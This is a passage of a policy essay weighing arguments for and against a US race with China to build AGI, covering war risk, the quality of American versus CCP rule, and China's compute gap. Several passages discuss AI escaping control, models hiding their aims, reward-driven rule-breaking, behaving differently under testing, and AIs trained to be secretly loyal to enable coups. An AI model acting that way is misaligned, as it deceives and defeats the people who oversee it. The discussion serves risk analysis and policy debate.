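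Competitors can also keep racing when winning is no longer worthwhile. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between AI companies and finds that in a large enough market they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), however, uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

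Some cooperation doesn't depend on trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its bombs. A country could likewise share methods for keeping AI under control, and even a country committed to racing should want its rival to have them. But a method for making AI reliably obedient may also make it more useful to an army, so sharing it could sometimes strengthen the rival's military.

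### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that nobody would have a reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions make a race likely to end in war, loss of control over the AI or the end of American democracy.

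If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders would have reason to stop it while they could. They would not want a full nuclear war, but they might hope that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would not lead to one.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its project, but the buildings, chips and electricity involved would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it could still win, but only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants for safety is the kind of lead that would make China desperate.

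The best reply is that racing requires much less confidence than attacking. An American official who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being decisive might reasonably spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it as insurance, but a Chinese official who thinks the same would be reckless to bomb the United States. Both governments can therefore hold the belief that drives the race without being close to war.

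Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government would be most tempted to act if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

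If so, the danger of attack is fairly low now and would rise sharply near the end, which is when Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the American lead for a pause to do safety work. A six-month pause might make the AI safer, but it would also give China six more months to prevent what it knew was coming. He would have to hope that Chinese leaders took the pause as a sign of good faith.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about loss of control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up or interfere, and that speed would also leave people very little time to learn to control it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, only that it is more likely, and would be worse, if the technology is as powerful as racing advocates say. Amodei could answer that chip controls would let the United States pull ahead more slowly, over several years, because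 China lacks the hardware. That would leave more time for safety, but China would also have longer to see that it was losing.

Opponents of racing see a further danger even if the United States wins without a war and keeps control of its AI. The people in charge of the system, perhaps a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried and secret project would also have less oversight from Congress and the public. Advocates of racing can reasonably answer that a risk of dictatorship in Washington is still better than the certainty of one in Beijing, but they would then have to accept that the benefit of an American victory depends on who controls the AI.

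Katzke and Futerman conclude that self-interested countries would prefer mutual restraint, but they also give an example of a country that would not. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers being at China's mercy no better than extinction. A government that thought this way would go ahead, even though humanity as a whole would be safer if it stopped.

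The two authors reply that an agreement with inspections could lower the 20%. In their example, restraint becomes the better choice if that figure falls below 10%, which even a fairly weak agreement might achieve. But the example shows that people who accept all the authors' warnings about losing control can still disagree about racing, because they may differ on what to expect from China and on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

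### A suicide race

Tegmark makes a simpler argument in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 attack on Amodei's entente strategy. He calls the AGI race a suicide race, meaning that both sides lose as soon as either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He thinks this because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that they mostly train models not to say bad things, which may leave the models' aims unchanged, much as a committed Nazi could learn never to reveal his views.

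Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already break rules knowingly in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. This evidence makes confident promises that AGI will stay under control harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that AGI will escape control.

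The strongest reply to Tegmark came from a commenter on LessWrong, who pointed out that racing can be rational even if AGI is very likely to take over. If China will build AGI whatever the United States does, Americans face the danger even if their country holds back. Holding back only ensures that if anyone manages to control AGI, it will be China. The choice therefore depends on how likely a takeover is, how bad an AGI under China's control would be, and how likely China is to hold back if the United States does. The commenter complained that Tegmark had made no progress on these questions.

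The reply is logically sound, but it has limits. If every AGI were certain to escape human control, racing would gain the United States nothing and bring the disaster sooner. The reply is also much weaker if a careful builder is more likely than a hasty one to keep control, because racing would then make the American AGI more dangerous too. It is strongest if a takeover is likely but far from certain and China is determined to build AGI.

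Another commenter feared permanent dictatorship more than extinction. Tegmark answered that even someone with that fear would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He wants both countries to build only "tool AI", his name for AI that people can control, and to keep deterring each other with nuclear weapons. Companies would have to show in numbers that a system was safe, as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. AGI would not be allowed until it met that requirement. He expects each country to adopt such standards in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft.

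Medicines may be a poor guide to how safety standards for AGI would spread. A country that delays a new drug loses some of the drug's benefits, but it doesn't put itself at the mercy of a rival that approves the drug sooner. AGI standards would spread without a treaty only if both governments thought AGI would probably escape control. If leaders in Beijing put the risk at 5% and expected an enormous prize, they might well build it anyway.

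### If China were ahead

Someone could accept every promise made for American AI and still think racing is a mistake. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum assumes that American superintelligence would be safe, obedient and in good hands, then considers how Americans would feel if the positions were reversed.

In this scenario, China leads the AI race a few years from now. Its public models are about six months ahead of the American ones. Its AI industry is secretive, but the few American informants still inside report rumors that far better models are nearly finished. China refuses to discuss rules. Members of Congress begin to realize that China could have superintelligence at any moment, and that the United States might win a war now but would soon have no chance of winning one.

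In this scenario, the United States has already put most of its resources into catching up. Narrowing the gap to a few months wouldn't help, because a superintelligence that thinks thousands of times faster than people could do a great deal in that time. China won't give up a victory it has worked so hard for. Members of Congress decide that risking nuclear war is better than living under totalitarian AI, so they settle on an ultimatum that China must stop developing AI or face a preemptive nuclear strike.

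The essay then reverses the positions again and claims that China would do the same to the United States. It addresses the objection that the Soviet Union fell behind in the Cold War without attacking. The Soviets, it says, were safe even when they were behind, because no American defense could stop their missiles, but they would have had to act if the United States had begun to build a device that could. Superintelligence would be such a device, the essay argues, so an American victory "guarantees" nuclear destruction.

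Reversing the two countries' roles is a good way to show how an American lead would look from Beijing. Americans who would never trust a Chinese promise to use superintelligence kindly can hardly expect China to trust theirs. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" illustrates the problem without a fictional scenario, since for the CCP 1991 was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

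It works much less well as a prediction of nuclear war. In 1983 President Reagan announced a project much like the device the essay imagines, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to shield the United States from nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders were alarmed, but they protested and prepared countermeasures instead of attacking. The episode shows that starting such a project isn't enough to bring on a war. But many experts doubted that the shield would ever work, so we can't tell from this what the Soviets would have done if it had been nearly ready.

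China also has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and could not hope to destroy the American arsenal in a first strike. If it launched a nuclear attack, it would face near-certain destruction instead of possible domination by the United States. Even frightened leaders would have strong reasons to try something else first, such as stealing the models, sabotaging data centers or threatening Taiwan. Any of these could grow into a larger war. The essay gives good reason to fear a crisis, but not to assume that nuclear war is guaranteed.

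The essay proposes a worldwide moratorium on AI development, though it admits that this too would probably need a nuclear threat behind it. It argues that an early halt would at least give governments several years to build an inspection agency, bring in other countries and check for false alarms. As the leader, the United States could start by proving that it wasn't building superintelligence, which would take away China's reason to hurry. But this would only address Chinese fear, and advocates of racing also worry about Chinese ambition.

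### Preparing for either outcome

Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) agree in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race endangers the United States. They want the country to be able to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. They would make the AI industry and the systems it depends on more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The aim is to deter conflict, protect American technical progress and leave future leaders with as many options as possible. Jackson (2026), also at RAND, makes a related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for putting resilience and risk management at the center of a competitive AI strategy.

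Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missiles hidden on submarines, for example, meant that neither side had to fear losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack, so neither had to shoot first. Resilient data centers could similarly make an attack less tempting, because it couldn't stop the project. And if the United States could withstand whatever a Chinese lead brought, it would have less reason to panic about coming second. The strategy in effect tries to make premise 2 of the race argument false.

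Aschenbrenner would answer that no country can withstand a rival's decisive strategic advantage, so resilience would only delay defeat. Amodei's more moderate objection, that defenses keep up only in countries with comparable AI, is probably stronger. If he is right, the United States could withstand a Chinese lead only if it stayed close behind. But staying close is easier than staying first, and it leaves some room for delays.

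The strategy is weaker against misalignment. Stronger defenses might limit the damage from an AGI that escaped its builders' control, but a country that doesn't change the pace of AI development gets no extra time to prevent the escape.

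## The case that a Chinese lead would not be much worse

Most people who argue about racing assume premise 3, that an AGI that obeyed the CCP would do far more harm than one that obeyed Americans, and argue about timing and safety. The few writers who doubt this premise have different reasons. Some think AGI would leave any ruler with little motive to oppress people. Some accept the usual view of the Chinese government but expect whoever controlled an American AGI to be nearly as bad. Others put some trust in the CCP because they think a party so afraid of losing power would be quick to shut down a dangerous AI.

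### A ruler with nothing to fear

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity, there isn't much to win. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Alexander thinks the race matters only if AI brings a singularity, in which superintelligence makes thousands of years of progress in a few years. If people somehow keep control of that, he has trouble worrying about who they are. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody can revolt against someone who controls a singularity, "so why put them in camps?" He adds that there would be so much wealth that a ruler could give everyone a private paradise and hardly notice the cost.

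This works only if the ruler is "not actively a sadist", and Alexander admits that a lot depends on that condition. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet it. He expects some disputes to remain, such as when people may have children and who gets the nearest star systems, and he would let China's National People's Congress settle them if necessary. He concludes that the choice of ruler matters too little to justify a greater risk of extinction. In a later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he grants that the more important AI is, the more important it is "that the free world get it first". The two posts are compatible if the choice of ruler matters, but much less than survival.

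The weakest part of the argument is the idea that rulers repress people only out of fear. Chinese officials did fear separatist violence in Xinjiang, but they also made detainees learn Mandarin, recite Party slogans and give up religious customs, which looks like an attempt to turn Uyghurs into different people. For about 35 years, under the one-child policy, officials also forced abortions and sterilizations on women who threatened nobody, yet Alexander leaves the question of who may have children to the National People's Congress. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion ("USG" is the US government), one commenter notes that Xi keeps banning entertainment he considers decadent and tells young people that hardship builds character. A ruler with those views might use unlimited power to control how people live, even if nobody threatened him.

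Entrenched regimes have also seldom become less repressive. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s, no organized opposition has threatened it for decades, and it still runs prison camps. A defender of Alexander could fairly answer that the Kims only look secure, that they fear invasion and palace coups, and that the camps are the reason there is no opposition. No ruler has ever had the kind of security Alexander imagines, so there is no direct historical test of his claim.

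Some examples support his view. Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners in the Soviet labor camps, and after Mao's death the CCP loosened its grip on the economy and on private life. But both changes came only after the dictator died, and an AGI that could cure the diseases of old age might remove the opportunity for a similar change. Personal suffering also doesn't reliably make a ruler gentler. Xi and his family suffered in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political terror. The political scientist Victor Shih told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that Xi learned from it to make sure he was always on the winning side.

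Alexander also describes the world after the singularity but not how a ruler would get there. A government that had AGI but whose power was not yet secure would still have rivals to fear, and much better tools for dealing with them. Whatever it did to its opponents in those years might be hard to undo. If AGI brings no singularity, Alexander's point about spare star systems doesn't apply, and he has to rely on his other argument, which is about premise 2, that rivals soon catch up.

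Abundance also weakens his argument. Even harsh governments have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them some reason to keep people alive and reasonably healthy. A ruler with AGI would need no one, so he would have less reason to put people in camps but also less reason to look after them, and their welfare would depend on his goodwill. If wealth were nearly free, a little goodwill might be enough. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* also gives some of the Party's present abuses less weight over the very long run. But it isn't enough for a ruler not to be a sadist, because an indifferent one could also leave people with nothing.

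### Who would control an American AGI

A skeptic also doubts that Americans can count on goodwill from their own side. Particular people would give an American AGI its daily orders, perhaps a company's executives or a president and a few officials, because a whole electorate can't. People who prefer an American lead usually picture a democracy in charge instead. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter trusts the consciences of American technology founders to protect the country even from its own president. Another expects the government to take control as AI nears superintelligence, just as it would have taken charge of the atomic bomb if a private company had invented it.

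*AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, considers how such people could seize a country. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also at risk. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines loyal to him. The builders of an AI could train it to be secretly loyal to them, sell it to the army and wait for a chance to take power. A small group could also keep the strongest models for itself, which would make it better at strategy, hacking and weapons design than everyone else combined. Someone who wanted to rule the world might find it easier to take over the leading country from inside than to beat it from outside.

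A skeptic in the LessWrong discussion thought such a plot implausible at an AI company. It would need many brilliant researchers who would all do something plainly evil and illegal, trust one another not to cut anyone out at the last moment, and keep the plot secret. The reply was that the researchers might be AIs by then, and that a chief executive could simply order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. The skeptic is right about today's companies, but the need for so many human accomplices becomes less of an obstacle as companies hand over more of their research to AIs.

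A president would have less need of secrecy. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), describes how AI could strengthen the presidency even if nobody planned a coup. Today the law protects an official who refuses an unlawful order, and one who obeys may be prosecuted under the next president. An AI agent has no job to lose and no fear of prison, and its makers will probably build it to obey unless the law requires otherwise. It also won't leak, whereas the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. Courts would have trouble keeping pace too. A judge can stop a policy that takes months to carry out, but thousands of AI agents might finish before anyone filed a lawsuit.

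None of the three scholars opposes all use of AI in government, and some want a great deal of it. But the danger they describe is the one Amodei sees in Beijing, that obedient machines would free rulers from depending on people who might refuse, and it applies in any capital. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example from a democracy. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse. A fully obedient AI would have carried out those orders.

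This is the most serious argument against premise 3, but it reduces the difference between the two leads without removing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an American lead ends in dictatorship, and that the dictator would be exactly as bad as the CCP. An American lead would then keep 70% of its advantage over a Chinese one. At 50% it would keep half. To conclude that a Chinese lead would be hardly any worse, someone has to think that an American dictatorship is close to certain, or that it would be worse than CCP rule. The second view isn't absurd, because the CCP has about 100 million members and some internal rivalries, whereas a plotter with a loyal machine army would answer to nobody. But Xi has already purged most of his rivals, and an AGI would make him less dependent on the rest of the Party too.

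### Would American checks survive?

A dispute in 2026 tested how well some American checks work. In February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of its AI, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes".

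The word "lawful" excludes less than it seems to, because the government can legally buy Americans' location, browsing and credit card data from private firms, and AI can now analyze it all. OpenAI later said it was adding more protections. Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI's deal* (2026) asks what the point of winning would be if Washington built "a China-like surveillance state anyway". It also acknowledges that Anthropic could object in public and sue, which would be unthinkable for a Chinese company.

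The lawsuits had mixed results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the Pentagon and wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation 2–1 (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)), so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems. The courts gave a critic of the government a real hearing and a partial victory, but the first ruling took six months, and the military had long since found another supplier.

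Six months could be far too long if AGI developed quickly. Elections could also come too late. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that American voters will get several chances to change the country's direction before anything locks in, while people in China may get none. But a president who gained control of AGI just after an election could have two years before the next one. And a president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would not obey him if he stayed. The press would also be a weaker check, because it depends on leaks and AI agents wouldn't leak.

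Still, Americans can strengthen these checks before they need them. Forethought suggests that Congress require agencies to log what their AI systems do, limit how much autonomous force any one person can command, and require several people to authorize its use. Other proposals would have government AI follow the law even when its users tell it not to. Congress could attach such rules to the defense and intelligence bills it passes every year. Congress may not act, and O'Keefe and colleagues think it has long been losing power to presidents. But it has the authority to impose these rules, while China's legislature has no comparable power over Xi.

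China has some checks of its own. One commenter argues that the masses can force the Party back on track when its leaders become unpopular. This has some merit, since street protests in November 2022 came just before the government abandoned its harsh Covid lockdowns. But AI surveillance would make it easier to find the organizers before anyone reached the street. The press would be little help, since people in China are not even allowed to discuss Xi's wealth, according to a guest on a Lawfare podcast. AGI would weaken the checks in both the US and China, but China has fewer, and no one outside the Party can add new ones.

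### How the two governments behave now

A June 2026 post on LessWrong compared the two governments' conduct. The writer, a citizen of an American ally, had once assumed that China must not win, but concluded that a Chinese victory was unlikely, because China is short of chips, and would not be much worse than an American one. The post makes three comparisons, some stronger than others.

The first is about how each government already uses AI. Anthropic had listed Chinese abuses, and the writer replied with an American list that included illegal wars, hacking, an attempt to punish a company that had safety concerns, and openness to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Some of this is accurate. Forethought cites reports that Claude played a part in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela's president and helped with targeting in the war with Iran, though Claude's involvement doesn't settle whether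 those operations broke international law. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon had punished a critic, but the appeals court in the other case thought the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic were reasonable. The Pentagon's insistence on keeping the option of mass surveillance is alarming, but China has already built such a system and used it against the Uyghurs.

The two lists also differ in that most of the American harms are done abroad and most of the CCP's are done at home. China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979. A person in Tehran and a person in Xinjiang could therefore compare the two governments honestly and disagree about which is worse.

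The writer next compares how each country shares the wealth it already has. The United States has had the world's largest economy for decades and remains very unequal, so the writer expects an American AGI to entrench an oligarchy. A participant in the earlier LessWrong discussion predicted that China would distribute the gains from AGI more fairly, because its government keeps capitalists under control. That prediction is probably too generous to China. Xi has campaigned for "common prosperity" and against extreme poverty, but he also condemns what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions he has preferred subsidizing strategic industries to giving consumers money. The United States spends a larger share of its income on public pensions and health care than China does. AGI might change either government's policy by making generous benefits much cheaper. The June writer, too, would rather have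 American companies handle the abundance, but calls this the better of two bad options.

The last comparison is about world opinion, and the writer is right that both countries have negative net approval. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. Median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Net approval, which subtracts disapproval, was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest American figure on record.

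The surveys don't quite support the writer's inference that most people would be uncomfortable with either superpower winning the race. People in 45% of the countries disapproved of both powers on balance, and Gallup asked about the two powers' leaders, not about who should have AGI. Ratings of the United States have ranged from 30% to 49% since the late 2000s, depending largely on the president, while China's have changed little. That is some evidence for the argument about turnover in office, since foreigners who dislike an American government have reason to expect a different one within a few years. They would no longer have reason to expect this if AGI ended that turnover.

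### Citizens of neither country

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, a poster who was neither American nor Chinese accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AGI would serve the interests of whichever great power built it, and asked what life would be like for a noncitizen under each. Much of the case for an American lead doesn't help answer this question, because elections, courts and the Bill of Rights mainly protect people inside the United States, and a Nigerian or a Peruvian can't vote there.

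Some replies did address foreigners. One commenter pointed out that people from almost every country have relatives or descendants in the United States, many of whom care about the old country and can vote. An American government that mistreated Nigeria would therefore offend some of its own citizens. China's population is more than 90% Han Chinese, and few foreign peoples have a constituency there. There is no good evidence for the same commenter's further suggestion that a Chinese AGI might kill everyone who isn't Han.

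Another commenter argued that Americans tend to regard democracy as good for everyone, while a Chinese government might think its system suits China and leave other people alone as long as they did it no harm. The United States could then be more likely than China to impose its values on the whole world, even though its values are more attractive. Someone who mainly wants to live under a government of their own would then have a reason to prefer a Chinese lead.

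People disagree about whether China would leave other countries alone. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes several things Americans might mean by losing. China might overthrow Western governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copied it, or merely become strong enough that nobody could overthrow the CCP. Panickssery thinks that the fear of conquest is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation, and that some advocates of racing really want an advantage they could use to change China's government. The distinction matters a great deal to premise 3 because conquest would harm foreigners much more than China being copied or becoming secure.

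But China's restraint so far is limited evidence of what it would do with AGI, because it has been weaker than the United States throughout that period. It has been pushier where it is strong, as the Philippines has found in the South China Sea. Taiwan would have good reason to worry whatever happened elsewhere. The United States has fought many wars as the strongest country, but it has also left dozens of weaker democracies to govern themselves when it could have dominated them. That gives foreigners some idea of how it behaves with a large advantage, though AGI would make the advantage much larger.

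Americans are less afraid than their politicians are of China overtaking the United States. In a January 2026 poll designed by scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), most respondents thought it would be bad if China overtook the United States in power and influence, but 62% said their own lives would not get worse. They were probably thinking of trade and prestige, so their answers don't show what they think about a Chinese AGI that could disarm the United States.

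### A party that wants brakes

Shih gave Patel another reason to think better of a Chinese lead when he discussed a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whose responsibilities include science and cybersecurity. Ding had said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih took this seriously. He said Chinese leaders are very afraid that someone outside the Party, or even inside it, will use AI to usurp its power, so the brakes matter as much to them as the AI. He expects them to place people with the authority to stop AI in agencies and companies. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team with that power.

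The June post argued that this reverses the usual view, because the more a government cares about keeping power, the more willing it should be to shut down a machine that might take it away. American officials, by contrast, are reluctant to interfere with private companies and might act only after a public scandal.

This argument has considerable merit, but Shih's own example suggests a limit. He said the team at DeepSeek would act if material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, spread faster than censors could remove it. A model that quietly deceived its developers while helping the Party might not prompt the team to act. The Party was also very enthusiastic about DeepSeek's success, and Shih expects it to invest heavily in AI. The power to slow or stop a project is useful only if someone dares to report a problem. In Wuhan at the start of the Covid pandemic, police reprimanded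 a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new virus. An engineer who found something wrong with a prized national model would have reason to fear similar treatment.

Even if Shih is entirely right, his argument concerns AI that escapes control, so it bears on premise 4, not premise 3. People often confuse the two issues. In the discussion *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, two participants made claims that could both be true. One would not bet on the United States to "hit the big red button" when an AI project became dangerous. The other replied that people who fear a Chinese victory mostly fear what China would do with the future, not that it would be worse at preventing an AI takeover.

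If AGI is controllable, the same fear is a reason to expect worse from the CCP. The party puts people in every internet company to stop subversive messages, so it would have an obvious use for a machine that could read every message.

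## Whether China would build AGI if the United States held back

Premise 1, that China will build AGI soon even if the United States holds back, depends on whether Chinese developers can build it, whether they and their government want to, and whether they could keep up their present pace without American models to learn from. Their dependence on American models may matter more than their ability to anyone considering a slowdown, because a country that advances partly by copying will advance more slowly when there is less to copy. People who quote the gap between the two countries are usually thinking only of ability.

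### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of model ability. By that measure, the most capable model at any given time from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind.

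Then in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes it as performing near the frontier and costing 40% less. On the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

How far Kimi K3 appears to be behind the US frontier depends heavily on the choice of tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's list had no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was only about six weeks behind on a popular index that gives most of its weight to short coding problems and office-style tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. In advanced mathematics, it still trailed an American model that was seven months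 old.

Kimi K3 did worst at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. If a short lead matters mainly in cyberwarfare, as the Firefox example suggested, the American lead is larger in the area that matters most.

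All these figures measure the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. But someone planning a pause needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model, and that takes longer if the leader has been improving faster. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot or its rival Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April 2026 launch, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. Even this may be too short, since American companies have not released some of their strongest models.

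More recent reports seem to disagree about whether China is catching up. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because a gap in test scores can shrink while a gap in time grows. If one model scores 98% and another 96%, they look nearly equal, but the weaker one makes twice as many mistakes. The same caution applies to the 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index, reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

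Five to nine months is a reasonable summary of how far Chinese developers trail the leaders in general ability. They are clearly good enough to stay close behind. It is harder to judge whether they could reach AGI first, with nobody ahead of them, partly because they have much less computing power.

### The shortage of chips

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cites an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei would make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei could still be increasing its output, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. Export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's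 AI sector.

The Huawei figure implies a gap of 25 to 1, much wider than 11 to 1, because it covers only one Chinese company's output. Chinese developers also use many American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to press reports, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The controls allow this because they cover selling chips but not renting them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

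President Trump has also loosened the controls by letting Nvidia sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. In *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Janet Egan and James Sanders warn that such sales threaten one of the main American advantages. The 11 to 1 estimate therefore assumes a policy that the US government has only partly followed.

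Anthropic would benefit from tighter controls, but Epoch AI found a similar ratio by comparing companies. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. ByteDance and Alibaba are much richer, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese companies is probably narrower.

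The shortage also affects the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but it uses only a small part of them at a time, which saves compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* guesses that it uses 65 billion at a time, compared with 650 billion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't publish these figures, so the guesses could be far off.

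Scarce compute has to some extent forced Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods, as critics of export controls say, and American companies have adopted some of those methods. But Epoch AI doubts that scarcity gives Chinese developers an edge, because finding a better method takes many experiments, and experiments use most of a developer's compute. American companies can also pay more for talent. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

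Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap with the United States much in the next two or three years, but is uncertain about the longer run because Chinese chipmakers may improve. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap in AI between the two countries may be widening.

Chinese models are less than a year behind American ones, despite a tenfold shortage of compute. If a Chinese company tripled its compute every year, it would need about two years to reach what an American rival has now. Chinese developers must therefore be making up the difference in some other way, perhaps by using compute more efficiently, copying, or both.

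### What the Chinese government wants

Most specialists on Chinese policy doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, that most of their influential advisers didn't think it was close, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. The government's main program, AI+, promotes the use of AI across the economy. Xi's remarks, quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*, are mostly about combining AI with industry and upgrading older factories.

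Some researchers disagree. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning. It points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry have backed since 2020. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an earlier study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but the study found enough work on the foundations of AGI to conclude that China's stated interest was genuine.

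Both sides can be right, since a large government can pay for an AGI institute without staking the economy on it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, considers four interpretations of what China is doing and concludes that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of them all. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

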